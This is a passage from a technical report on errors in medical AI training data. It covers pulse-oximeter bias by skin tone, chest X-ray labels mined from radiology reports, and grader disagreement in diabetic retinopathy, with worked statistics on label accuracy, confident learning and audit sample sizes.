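| Sjoding and colleagues, 178 hospitals | 92–96% | below 88% | 6.2% | 17.0% |
| Wong and colleagues | 88% or more | below 88% | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| OpenOximetry | 90% or more | below 90% | 6.6% | 18.9% |

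The gap runs in the same direction in every row, but its size depends partly on the definition. Wong and colleagues included every reading of 88% or more, and their average reading was 97%, so many of their pairs came from patients with plenty of oxygen. Sjoding and colleagues looked only at the range where a hidden problem is most likely.

The pattern also appears in children. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports rates of hidden low oxygen of 5.8% for White patients and 9.6% for Black patients. The systematic review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* finds that hidden low oxygen is likely more common among Black patients, but that the evidence is insufficient for firm conclusions about unequal clinical harm.

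Most of the hospital studies use recorded race as a stand-in for skin tone. Nearly all also pool devices from different manufacturers, as *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* points out, so they can't show which ones are at fault. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. They tested five named fingertip models, which England's health service had supplied to covid patients at home, on 903 adults in 24 intensive care units. They measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer and collected 11,018 pairs of readings.

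At the same arterial value, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin, depending on the device. This small difference had a large effect on missed cases. Across the five devices, when the arterial value was 92% or lower, 1.2% to 26.9% of readings were above 94% for light skin, compared with 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. False alarms were rarer with dark skin. The root-mean-square error showed no clear pattern by skin tone.

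For example, suppose a patient's true saturation is 92%, the device's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the patient seeks help at a reading of 94% or below. With no bias, 16% of readings are falsely reassuring. An upward bias of 1 point nearly doubles that share, to 31%, but raises the root-mean-square error only from 2.0 to 2.2 points.

### What an average conceals

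An average over all patients mostly describes the largest group. In the pooled Michigan pairs, the rate of hidden low oxygen is 5.3%, much closer to the 3.6% for White patients than to the 11.7% for Black patients. Similarly, if a device is unbiased for 90% of test patients and reads 2 points too high for the rest, its mean error is 0.2 points, which looks harmless. In the OpenOximetry data, too, average agreement with arterial values was acceptable.

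Averaging over saturation levels can hide just as much. All five devices in Martin and colleagues' study read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones, so the errors partly cancel. At high saturations, the extra percentage points that the devices read on dark skin bring the reading closer to the true value. About two-thirds of the arterial values were above 94%, where an error of a point or two rarely changes a decision. A useful accuracy report therefore gives the bias and standard deviation separately for each group and saturation range, plus the share of low values that the device misses.

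### Who gets a blood test

Paired readings in routine records come from an unusual set of patients. Arterial puncture is invasive, so doctors order it mainly for people who are seriously ill or whose condition is unclear, which makes the absent tests a case of informative missingness. In Wong and colleagues' data, 86% of the pairs came from intensive care. Staff drew arterial blood in 5.6% of encounters with White patients, 3.4% with Asian patients, 2.8% with Black patients and 1.9% with Hispanic patients, despite similar scores for respiratory and cardiovascular failure.

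This selection could distort the error rates in either direction. Poor blood flow to the fingers worsens the bias related to skin tone, and it is common in critical illness, so rates from intensive care may be too high for other patients. The rates could also be too low, because a falsely reassuring reading gives a doctor less reason to order the blood test that would reveal the error. Errors missed this way never enter the data, and they may be most common in the groups with the highest readings.

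*Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found that pulse oximeters missed low blood oxygen more often in Black than in White patients on general wards of the US Veterans Health Administration, so the difference also occurs outside intensive care. But this study, too, included only patients whose clinicians had ordered a blood test. Martin and colleagues reduced this selection problem by placing the study devices on patients just before routine blood sampling and keeping the readings out of clinical decisions. However, their patients were all on ventilators, whereas the devices are meant for home use.

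### Device rules in 2026

Martin and colleagues report that the current international standard for pulse oximeters requires observations from only 10 people, sets no requirement for skin tone and relies on the root-mean-square error alone. The standard is under revision. Britain's regulator expects but doesn't require compliance with it.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended in 2013 that manufacturers test devices on people with diverse skin tones, but few report doing so. According to the trade magazine Sleep Review, researchers led by a team at Johns Hopkins found that only 25% of FDA clearance summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 search terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the guidance.

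A stricter draft, the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends tests on at least 150 people, with 20 to 24 pairs of readings each, and limits how far the bias may vary with skin tone. Martin and colleagues consider the limit too loose because it would allow a 1.5-point difference in bias across most of the range of skin tones, about as much as the worst of their five devices showed. The draft isn't binding, and in October 2026 Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that finalising it was a second-tier priority for the coming fiscal year.

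Companies still advertise accuracy as a single number. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) gives the accuracy of a newly cleared sensor as 1.6% A_RMS across diverse skin tones. That figure alone is consistent with no bias or with a bias of 1.5 percentage points and a standard deviation of about 0.6.

### The reading as a model input

Many models for hospital patients use oxygen saturation as a feature. If a patient's true saturation is 89% but the oximeter shows 93%, the model receives a reading that makes the patient look healthier than they are.

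*Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pulse oximeter readings carry information about race. The researchers matched 844 Black and 844 White intensive care patients on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness, and trained models to predict each patient's recorded race. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient from one group above a random patient from the other; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Models reached 0.72 with oximeter readings but 0.60 with oxygen values from arterial blood. The typical oximeter reading was 99% for Black and 98% for White patients, while the typical arterial values were almost identical, at 97.6% and 97.4%.

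The gap between 0.72 and 0.60 is consistent with a device error that varies with skin tone, and it shows that a model can detect a difference of one point. The study didn't test clinical predictions, so it doesn't show that they are worse for Black patients.

### The reading as part of a label

An oximeter error does more damage in a label than in an input, because it changes both what the model learns to predict and the labels used to test it. For example, sleep laboratories diagnose sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep, and grade its severity by counting breathing disturbances. They often count a disturbance only if the oximeter shows a large enough fall in saturation. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (Azarbarzin and colleagues, 2026) examined disturbances that were visible in the airflow. The share that also met a criterion of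 a 4% fall in saturation was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one cohort and 20% lower in another.

To explain this result, the error has to grow as saturation falls, because a constant offset cancels out when one reading is subtracted from another. If an oximeter is correct at 96% and reads 1 point too high at 92%, a true fall of 4 points appears as 3, and the disturbance isn't counted. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) found that the gap in bias between racial groups widened at lower readings.

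Azarbarzin and colleagues compared the oximeter with airflow and heart rate, not with arterial blood, so they can't rule out a physiological difference in how far saturation falls. But severity scores based on heart rate showed no comparable racial gap. Among Black participants, these scores were also associated with cardiovascular events or death, while the oxygen-based scores had no significant association. A model trained on the oxygen-based scores would learn to rate the same disturbed breathing as milder in Black patients, and testing it against those scores would not reveal this.

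Oximeter error can also distort severity scores in intensive care. The respiratory part of the SOFA score, which rates organ failure, uses arterial oxygen, but researchers often substitute the oximeter reading when a patient has no blood gas result. This substitution makes patients with hidden low oxygen look less ill than they are. In Wong and colleagues' data, 20.6% of Black patients with hidden low oxygen died in hospital, compared with 14.7% of those without it. Among White patients, the figures were 26.1% and 15.0%.

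Treatment decisions can also serve as labels, and doctors consult oximeter readings when making them. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, estimated how ventilation of Black patients would change if their oxygen measurements followed the pattern of comparable White patients. In two large American databases, they found minimal effects on whether patients received invasive ventilation and more pronounced effects on how long it lasted. The sizes of the effects differed between the databases. Labels for the duration of ventilation are therefore more suspect than labels for its use. The estimates reflect more than device error, because the oxygen measurements included arterial values as well as oximeter readings.

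### When a model can correct the bias

Whether a flexible model can learn to compensate for a biased input depends mostly on the label. If the label is independent of the oximeter, such as death within 30 days, a model may learn that a reading of 93% means more risk for some patients than for others, if its inputs distinguish those patients. A model can also learn a correction directly from arterial values. *Development and validation of a bedside-available machine learning model to predict discrepancies* describes a model that predicts the gap between the oximeter and arterial blood from simple bedside information.

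If the label comes from an oximeter, the training data contain no evidence of the error. Training to minimise squared error pushes the model's predictions towards the average label for each combination of inputs, which is the average true value plus the average bias. If the inputs reveal skin tone, the model reproduces the bias in full. Otherwise it spreads the bias over everyone, so labels that are 2 points too high for 10% of people make predictions about 0.2 points too high for all.

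*Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) presents a model that estimates oxygen saturation from breathing, with oximeter readings as the "ground truth". The readings were higher on average for Black subjects, while the model's average predictions differed less between the two groups. The paper interprets this as the model correcting or reducing the oximeter's bias, which is plausible, but similar averages don't prove that individual predictions are right. Testing the model against the oximeter would not settle this, because wherever the model avoided an oximeter error, its prediction would be counted as wrong.

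The simplest correction is to subtract each racial group's mean error. How much this helps depends on the scatter that remains. In the study of hospitalised children, the bias was 3.5 points for White and 4.3 for Black patients, with a standard deviation of 5.0 in both groups. Subtraction would lower the root-mean-square error from 6.1 for White and 6.6 for Black patients to 5.0 for both. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* summarises a much larger set of readings by Burnett and colleagues, in which the bias was −0.2 for White and +0.6 for Black patients, with standard deviations of 6.3 and 9.1. Subtraction would barely reduce the error there, because nearly all the extra error for Black patients is scatter.

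Race is also a crude guide to an individual's skin tone, and a single correction per group doesn't account for how the bias changes with saturation. A better model would need measured skin tone, the make of the device and an indicator of blood flow to the finger, which hospital records rarely contain. It would also need arterial values from the kind of patients it will be used for. Routine pairs come mostly from intensive care, so developers can't assume that a correction learned from them holds for someone using a fingertip oximeter at home.

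## Label accuracy: chest X-rays labelled from radiology reports

PTB-XL received no score for label noise because most of its recordings have only one set of labels. The large public chest X-ray collections have the same limitation. Their labels come from software that searched the reports radiologists had written for patient care, because relabelling hundreds of thousands of images by hand would cost too much. But radiologists have since re-read samples of the images, which provides direct evidence of how often such labels are wrong.

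### From report to label

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released the first of these collections in 2017. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) labelled 108,948 images for eight findings. Two programs searched each report for disease names, and hand-written grammatical rules then discarded any disease that the radiologist had ruled out or only suspected. For example, in "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", the rules have to apply "clear of" to all three conditions. The collection later grew to 112,120 images and 14 findings, under the name ChestX-ray14.

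Wang and colleagues had no expert labels for their own reports, so they tested the software on hand-annotated reports from another collection, OpenI. About 90% of the labels it assigned were right, and it found 91% of the labels the annotators had assigned. The test did not check whether the labels matched the images.

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, labelled 224,316 images from Stanford Hospital with software that works in three stages:

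1. It searches the "impression", the report's summary, for phrases that radiologists had listed for each of 14 categories.
2. It classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. It looks for some expressions of doubt before it looks for negations, so "cannot exclude pneumothorax" counts as uncertain and not as negative.
3. It combines the mentions. One positive mention makes the label positive, and a category that the report never mentions stays blank. Developers usually treat a blank as negative.

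In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) applied the same software and a similar program, NegBio, to the reports for 377,110 images from a Boston hospital. They used the impression where there was one (83% of reports) and otherwise the longer "findings" section or the last section. A radiologist then labelled 687 of the reports by hand. The software was scored by F1, which combines the share of mentions found with the share of detections that were right. Its score was 0.97 for mentions of pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) but 0.47 for detecting that a radiologist was unsure about pneumonia.

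### Misread reports and missing findings

A label can be wrong because the software misread the report, or because the report doesn't state what the image shows. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019) measured both kinds of error on 1,000 chest X-ray studies, most of them abnormal. One group of radiologists labelled the images, while another group and the CheXpert software each labelled the reports. In the table, consolidation means that fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces.

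| | Any abnormality | Enlarged heart | Consolidation | Device or foreign body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive according to the images | 728 | 121 | 143 | 186 |
| Positive according to the reports | 683 | 37 | 257 | 81 |
| Image findings that the report also contains | 67% | 11% | 63% | 43% |
| Report findings that the image readers also saw | 72% | 35% | 36% | 98% |
| Positive according to the software | 726 | 240 | 291 | 131 |
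| Report findings that the software detected | 86% | 86% | 67% | 38% |
| Software's findings that the report supports | 81% | 13% | 59% | 24% |

For an enlarged heart, the two errors have opposite effects on the count. The reports omitted nearly nine in ten of the enlarged hearts that image readers saw, while the software labelled more than six times as many as the reports mentioned. A total close to the true number would therefore not show that the individual labels were accurate.

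Radiologists write reports to answer another doctor's question, so they often leave out pacemakers, changes due to age and anything that hasn't changed since the last X-ray. They also know the patient's history, which can lead them to diagnose something the image alone doesn't establish.

In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) excluded software error by having two radiologists in Cambridge label 650 images without the reports and, separately, the 650 reports without the images. Across 12 findings, 59% of positive image labels were negative in the reports, and 40% of positive report labels were negative in the images. Software that read the reports perfectly would therefore still produce these differences.

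The image labels are also open to doubt, because the readers had no patient history and agreed with each other much less about images than about reports. When an image label and a report label differ, it isn't always clear which is wrong.

Labels also depend on which section of the report they come from. When Fytas and colleagues labelled the findings and impression sections of the same MIMIC-CXR reports separately, the two sets of labels agreed with an average Cohen's kappa of only 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

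### Oakden-Rayner's audit

The best-known check of ChestX-ray14 is by a single radiologist, Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*. Oakden-Rayner first browsed about 100 random images per category to learn what the labels seemed to mean, then reviewed 50 others per category, judging only whether the finding named in each image's label was visible. A permissive rule counted a label as confirmed if the image could plausibly show the finding, and a stricter rule was closer to clinical practice. The table compares the share of positive labels confirmed under each rule with the share that Wang and colleagues had found correct on OpenI reports.

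| Label | Correct according to OpenI reports | Confirmed in images, permissive rule | Confirmed in images, clinical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Nodule | 96% | 76% | 64% |
| Pleural effusion | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Fibrosis | not tested | 46% | 26% |
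| Emphysema | not tested | 14% | 10% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% | 62% |

The emphysema labels were unreliable because the word has two meanings. Doctors use it for both a lung disease and air trapped under the skin, and 86% of the images with this label showed air under the skin.

The pneumothorax labels are less useful than they look. About 80% of the images with this label showed a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, and in many of these the lung was no longer visibly collapsed. Among images without a drain, the audit confirmed only 60% of labels. A model trained on these labels could score well by detecting drains, yet fail to find patients who still need one.

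Oakden-Rayner reviewed only images that already had the label, so the audit can't show how many findings the labels missed. It also relies on one person's reading of images with reduced contrast. The permissive rule partly compensates for this by counting doubtful labels as correct.

### Later expert relabelling

CheXpert's better software still made labelling errors. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) had two radiologists review 120 images from each of two datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, with 20 images for each of six labels. Each radiologist agreed with 49% to 59% of the labels. At least one of them disputed the label on 70 CheXpert images, and for 64 of these the written report supported the radiologist, so the software had evidently misread the report.

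Agreement in MIMIC-CXR was lowest for "lung cancer", at 15% and 30%. Lung cancer isn't among the original 14 categories in either collection. The closest is "lung lesion", so part of this disagreement probably comes from renaming the label. The sample contained equal numbers of each label, so the overall figure isn't an error rate for either collection.

In another study of MIMIC-CXR, *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026) examined 1,080 X-rays on which radiologists had confirmed an enlarged heart. Only 14 had a positive label. Of the other 1,066, 1,011 had reports that didn't mention an enlarged heart, and 55 had reports that explicitly denied one.

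The 1.3% detection rate doesn't apply to all of MIMIC-CXR, because 1,998 of the 2,160 studies in this sample had the label "no finding", compared with about a third of studies in the whole collection. Nearly half of those 1,998 patients had an enlarged heart, so "no finding" is a poor guide to heart size.

### Language models as labellers

The labels in these audits came from hand-written rules, but language models now usually label reports more accurately. *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating radiology reports, includes a language-model labeller whose labels were clearly closer to experts' labels than those of existing labellers.

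*Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans, for 18 abnormalities. Of the new labels, 96.4% matched the public ones. Radiologists reviewed 97 of the disagreements and agreed with GPT-5.4 in 72. If those 97 are typical, about 2.7% of the public labels and about 0.9% of GPT-5.4's are wrong about what the report says, not counting errors that both make.

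A larger language model doesn't always label reports more accurately. *ChestPheNoT* (2026) describes small language models that a hospital can run on its own computers. One with 3 billion parameters beat a general-purpose model with 72 billion on 200 reports from NIH. It also beat CheXbert, an older neural network built for the task, by 2 points on those reports, but none of the small models matched CheXbert on MIMIC-CXR reports.

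Uncertain findings remain hard to extract from radiology reports. *ChestPheNoT* had its weakest results on them. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, GPT-4o labelled reports on X-rays of the collarbone, elbow and thumb with 98.1% to 99.0% accuracy but identified only some of the findings that people had marked as uncertain.

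These scores measure agreement with the report. *Who labels best* found that language models matched or beat hand-written rules on CT reports about blood clots in the lung, but it states that its reference standard came from reports, not from the scans. A language model that reads only the report can't identify an enlarged heart that the radiologist didn't mention.

### Why an accuracy of 93.5% can mislead

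Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show a finding. The labeller marks 80% of those images as positive and 95% of the rest as negative.

| | Positive label | Negative label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Finding absent | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Five metrics summarise the table.

| Metric | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all labels that are right | 935 ÷ 1,000 | 93.5% |
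| Sensitivity | Share of images with the finding that have a positive label | 80 ÷ 100 | 80% |
| Specificity | Share of images without the finding that have a negative label | 855 ÷ 900 | 95% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of positive labels that are right | 80 ÷ 125 | 64% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of negative labels that are right | 855 ÷ 875 | 97.7% |

The labels are 93.5% accurate, but more than a third of the positive ones are wrong. Accuracy is high mainly because most images lack the finding, so a program that labelled every image negative would be 90% accurate.

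The transition matrix, which gives the probability of each label for each true state, contains the sensitivity and specificity:

| True state | Positive label | Negative label |
|---|---|---|
| Finding present | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Finding absent | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If the labeller behaves the same way on another set of images, the matrix stays the same, but the positive predictive value changes with how common the finding is. It would be 94% if half the images showed the finding but only 14% if 1% did. Oakden-Rayner's percentages are positive predictive values, so they apply to ChestX-ray14 and not to the labelling software in general.

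A developer who knows the matrix can correct the apparent frequency of a finding. Here 12.5% of labels are positive, so the true share is (0.125 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 10%. This corrects the total, but the developer still can't tell from it which labels are wrong.

The same errors distort test results. Only 80 of the 125 images labelled positive show the finding, so a perfect model would have a measured sensitivity of 64%. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which a perfect model's measured sensitivity fell to about 53% when 10% of images showed the finding and the labeller had perfect sensitivity but 90% specificity.

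### Estimating errors from one label per image

When each image has only one label, a model's predictions can be used to check it. The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang introduced in 2021. The numbers below are invented, but the labels are the same 125 positive and 875 negative ones as in the example above.

1. **Out-of-sample predictions.** The developer divides the images into, say, five parts, trains a model on four and applies it to the fifth, then repeats this for each part. Every image now has a predicted probability from a model that never saw its label. This matters because a model can memorise wrong labels that it has trained on.
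2. **Class thresholds.** The threshold for each class is the model's average confidence in that class among images with that label. Suppose the average probability of the finding is 0.60 among images with a positive label, and the average probability of no finding is 0.90 among those with a negative label. Separate thresholds prevent the method from treating a class as full of errors merely because the model is less confident about it.
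3. **The count matrix.** The method counts an image as a likely positive if its probability of the finding is at least 0.60, and as a likely negative if its probability of no finding is at least 0.90. It leaves out images that reach neither threshold. An image that reached both would go to the class with the higher probability.

| | Likely positive | Likely negative | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
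| Positive label | 70 | 30 | 25 |
| Negative label | 12 | 588 | 275 |

4. **Scaling.** Among the counted images, 30% of positive labels and 2% of negative labels look wrong. Applied to all 125 and 875 labels, these rates give about 38 false positives and 18 missed findings. The true numbers in the example are 45 and 20.
5. **Flagged cases.** The 42 images whose label conflicts with the likely class go to a radiologist for review, or the developer removes them before retraining.

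The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, which isn't the case for chest X-rays. A model trained on ChestX-ray14's emphysema labels would mostly learn to recognise air under the skin. It would give the few images of lung emphysema a low probability, so the method might flag their correct labels as errors and accept the wrong ones. The method might also flag a correct pneumothorax label because the image shows no drain. Models can also give correct labels a low probability when an image is hard or rare, so a low probability alone doesn't show that a label is wrong.

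The skin cancer experiment by Hekler and colleagues allows a rough test on medical images, because biopsies showed that the dermatologists' label was wrong for 134 of the 384 test images. The published scores imply that the network trained on the dermatologists' labels disagreed with about 46 of the wrong labels and about 50 of the 250 correct ones. A reviewer who checked those 96 labels would find about 46 errors and miss the other two-thirds, where the network agreed with the wrong label. Checking 96 images at random would find about 34 errors, which is not many fewer. Confident learning's thresholds could shorten the list of labels to check, but they can't expose an error that the model has learned to repeat.

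*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2022) describes a related method that is better at separating wrong labels from hard images. It ranks an image higher for relabelling when the model's prediction contradicts the label, and lower when the prediction is uncertain. In simulated relabelling of everyday photographs and chest X-rays, this corrected labels up to four times as effectively as choosing images at random.

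### Random errors and errors that depend on the image

If the transition matrix is the same for every image, wrong labels do surprisingly little harm to a model with enough training data. With the rates from the example,

P(positive label | image) = 0.05 + 0.75 × P(finding | image)

A model that learns to predict the label therefore ranks images in the same order as one that predicts the finding. Its probabilities are inaccurate, but a developer can correct them with the matrix. The main drawback is that the signal is weaker, so the model needs more images.

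Label errors that depend on the image can change the order in which a model ranks images. Suppose one type of image always shows an enlarged heart, but only 20% of the reports mention it because the patients' condition is long known. In a second, borderline type, half of the patients have an enlarged heart, and the reports mention it in 80% of those cases. The probability of a positive label is 20% for the first type and 40% for the second, so the model ranks the borderline hearts above the clearly enlarged ones. More data of the same kind would reinforce this error.

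In experiments, errors in report labels sometimes harm the trained model and sometimes have little effect. Irvin and colleagues trained a model on CheXpert's report labels and tested it on 500 X-ray studies against the majority vote of five radiologists who had read the images. For four of five findings, the model did at least as well as the report labels, even when every uncertain label was counted as correct. Training had apparently averaged out some of the label errors.

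The skin cancer experiment, by contrast, showed clear harm. The dermatologists' errors followed visible features of the lesions, but they also affected a third of the images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of error type. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues couldn't test the effect of omitted hearts directly, because their sample had too few positive report labels to train a model for comparison.

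How developers treat uncertain labels can also matter. For atelectasis, Irvin and colleagues got an AUC of 0.86 by counting uncertain labels as positive and 0.81 by counting them as negative. Radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" apparently often mean that it is likely. For consolidation, counting uncertain labels as negative gave the higher AUC, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The GPT-4o study of arm and hand X-rays found no significant effect from uncertain labels.

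### Sizing an expert audit

No estimate from a model replaces a sample that experts have checked. If p is the expected share of correct labels and d is the acceptable margin of error, the number of labels to check for a 95% confidence interval is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

The most cautious assumption is p = 0.5, which requires 97 images for a margin of 10 percentage points and 385 for a margin of 5. Halving the margin requires about four times as many images. The size of the collection barely matters, so a random sample of 385 images is enough for 10,000 X-rays or 10 million.

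Once the results are in, the Wilson interval is more reliable than a simple margin for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%. For an observed share p̂ and z = 1.96, it is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Under Oakden-Rayner's permissive rule, 35 of 50 labels for an enlarged heart (70%) counted as correct, with a confidence interval of 56% to 81%. A sample of this size is large enough to reject the 100% from the OpenI test as a description of the images, but too small to rank most findings against each other. The 60% for pneumothorax without a drain comes from only about 10 images, so its interval is wider, from about 31% to 83%.

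A sensible rule for accepting labels uses the lower end of the confidence interval for their accuracy, since a small sample can look good by luck. Attaluri, Nasir and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Accurate Abnormality Mining from Radiology Reports*, reported their results this way for labels on more than 175,000 CT scans of the head. For 27 of the 30 keywords that occurred, the lower bound for the share of correctly labelled reports was above 85%. If an audit of n labels finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n, so 300 correct labels are still compatible with an error rate of 1%.

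Auditors should sample positive and negative labels separately. A simple random sample of 385 images from the worked example would include about 48 positive labels. Checking negative labels takes more work because errors among them are rare. If an auditor checked 400 negative labels from a large collection with the same rates and found 9 missed findings, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would be 1.2% to 4.2%. Even if the positive predictive value of 64% were exact, the labeller's sensitivity could be from about 68% to 88%.

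Repeat X-rays of one patient are not independent evidence. In ChestX-ray14, the 43% of patients with more than one study account for 84% of the images. A random sample of images with a rare finding could include the same patient several times, so drawing one image per patient is safer.

An audit can separate findings that the report omitted from those that the labelling software misread if one expert reads the image without seeing the label and another reads only the report. Better software can fix the misreadings, but the omissions require new labels from the images.

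## Disagreement between labellers: grading diabetic retinopathy

When several people label the same image independently, their disagreements are another way to find errors. PTB-XL mostly lacks such repeated labels, but eye specialists have graded some collections of retinal photographs several times for diabetic retinopathy. This is the damage that diabetes does to blood vessels in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye.

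### Five grades and why specialists differ

Most graders use the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale, which has five grades. The table simplifies the criteria.

| Grade | Main signs in the photograph |
|---|---|
| None | No abnormalities |
| Mild | Only microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that look like red dots |
| Moderate | More than microaneurysms, such as some small haemorrhages |
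| Severe | Widespread haemorrhages or marked changes in the vessels |
| Proliferative | Fragile new blood vessels, or bleeding from them |

Screening programmes often refer patients to an eye specialist when their retinopathy is graded moderate or worse, and *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* uses the same threshold.

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and clinical performance of deep learning models*, still name variation between observers as a common weakness of the scale. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, give the most detailed account of its causes. Graders can miss a microaneurysm because it is small, or mistake dust on the lens for one. They can also confuse a microaneurysm with a small haemorrhage, and if the photograph shows no other signs of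 disease, that distinction separates mild from moderate disease. The written definitions also have gaps. For example, they do not specify how many haemorrhages make a case severe when the photograph shows only the central retina.

Some graders followed different rules. Under the protocol for macular oedema, a related swelling at the centre of the retina, graders were to count fatty deposits within one optic-disc diameter of the centre, but some specialists had been counting them within two diameters.

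### What adjudication changed

Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs from EyePACS, an American screening network. Each specialist worked alone. They then reviewed every photograph they disagreed on, partly in live sessions, until they all agreed, a procedure called adjudication. Three general ophthalmologists also graded the photographs separately. The table compares everyone's grades with the adjudicated ones on the 1,813 photographs of adequate quality.

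| Grader | Moderate or worse cases found | Other cases correctly left out |
|---|---|---|
| Individual retina specialists | 74–82% | 99% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88% | 99% |
| Individual ophthalmologists | 75–76% | 98–99% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 84% | 98% |

The comparison favours the retina specialists a little, because each of them helped to set the grades they were scored against.

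Adjudication changed the specialists' majority grade for 113 photographs, or 6%. It raised 97 grades and lowered 16, so most of the specialists' errors were underestimates of disease. The majority had missed 25 of the 210 photographs with moderate or worse retinopathy, grading 22 of them as completely healthy.

A retina specialist then looked for the cause of each of the 193 differences between the ophthalmologists' majority grades and the adjudicated grades. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36%, artefacts for 20%, and confusion between microaneurysms and haemorrhages for 16%. Most of these are mistakes that a second look can correct.

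### Better grades and the model's score

Krause and colleagues also developed a model that grades retinopathy. They trained it on more than 1.6 million photographs without adjudicated grades. They used a further 3,737 photographs with adjudicated grades only for tuning, which included choosing the network's design and the resolution of its input images. The table gives the AUC of three versions of the model for detecting moderate or worse disease, measured first against the specialists' majority grades and then against the adjudicated grades.

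| Model | Majority grades | Adjudicated grades |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final | 0.986 | 0.986 |

Each row shows the same model, so any difference within a row comes from the reference grades. The majority grades overstated the performance of both weaker models.

For mild or worse disease, sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades but by only about 0.01 against the majority grades. A microaneurysm fills a pixel or less in the original images and about seven pixels in the sharper ones, so the model trained on sharper images could probably detect lesions that the earlier model couldn't. But the majority had graded 58 of the 125 mild cases as healthy, and a model that found the microaneurysms in those photographs scored lower for it. A developer with only the majority grades might have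 decided that sharper images weren't worth the extra computation.

It is less certain whether adjudication also improved the model. Krause and colleagues credit the small adjudicated tuning set with substantial improvements, but the final model also had more training images and a newer network design, and nobody repeated the work with majority grades in the tuning set. The study also does not show what effect adjudicated grades would have as training labels.

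### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of images on which two graders give the same answer. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, particularly if nearly all the images are healthy. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader assigned grades at random in their usual proportions. Krause and colleagues cite earlier studies of retinopathy grading with kappas from 0.40 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement.

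The correction makes kappa depend heavily on how common the disease is. In both examples below, two graders agree on 90 of 100 images.

| | Half positive | A tenth positive |
|---|---|---|
| Both say positive | 45 | 5 |
| Only the first grader says positive | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second grader says positive | 5 | 5 |
| Both say negative | 45 | 85 |
| Expected agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 |
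| Kappa | 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80 | 0.08 ÷ 0.18 = 0.44 |

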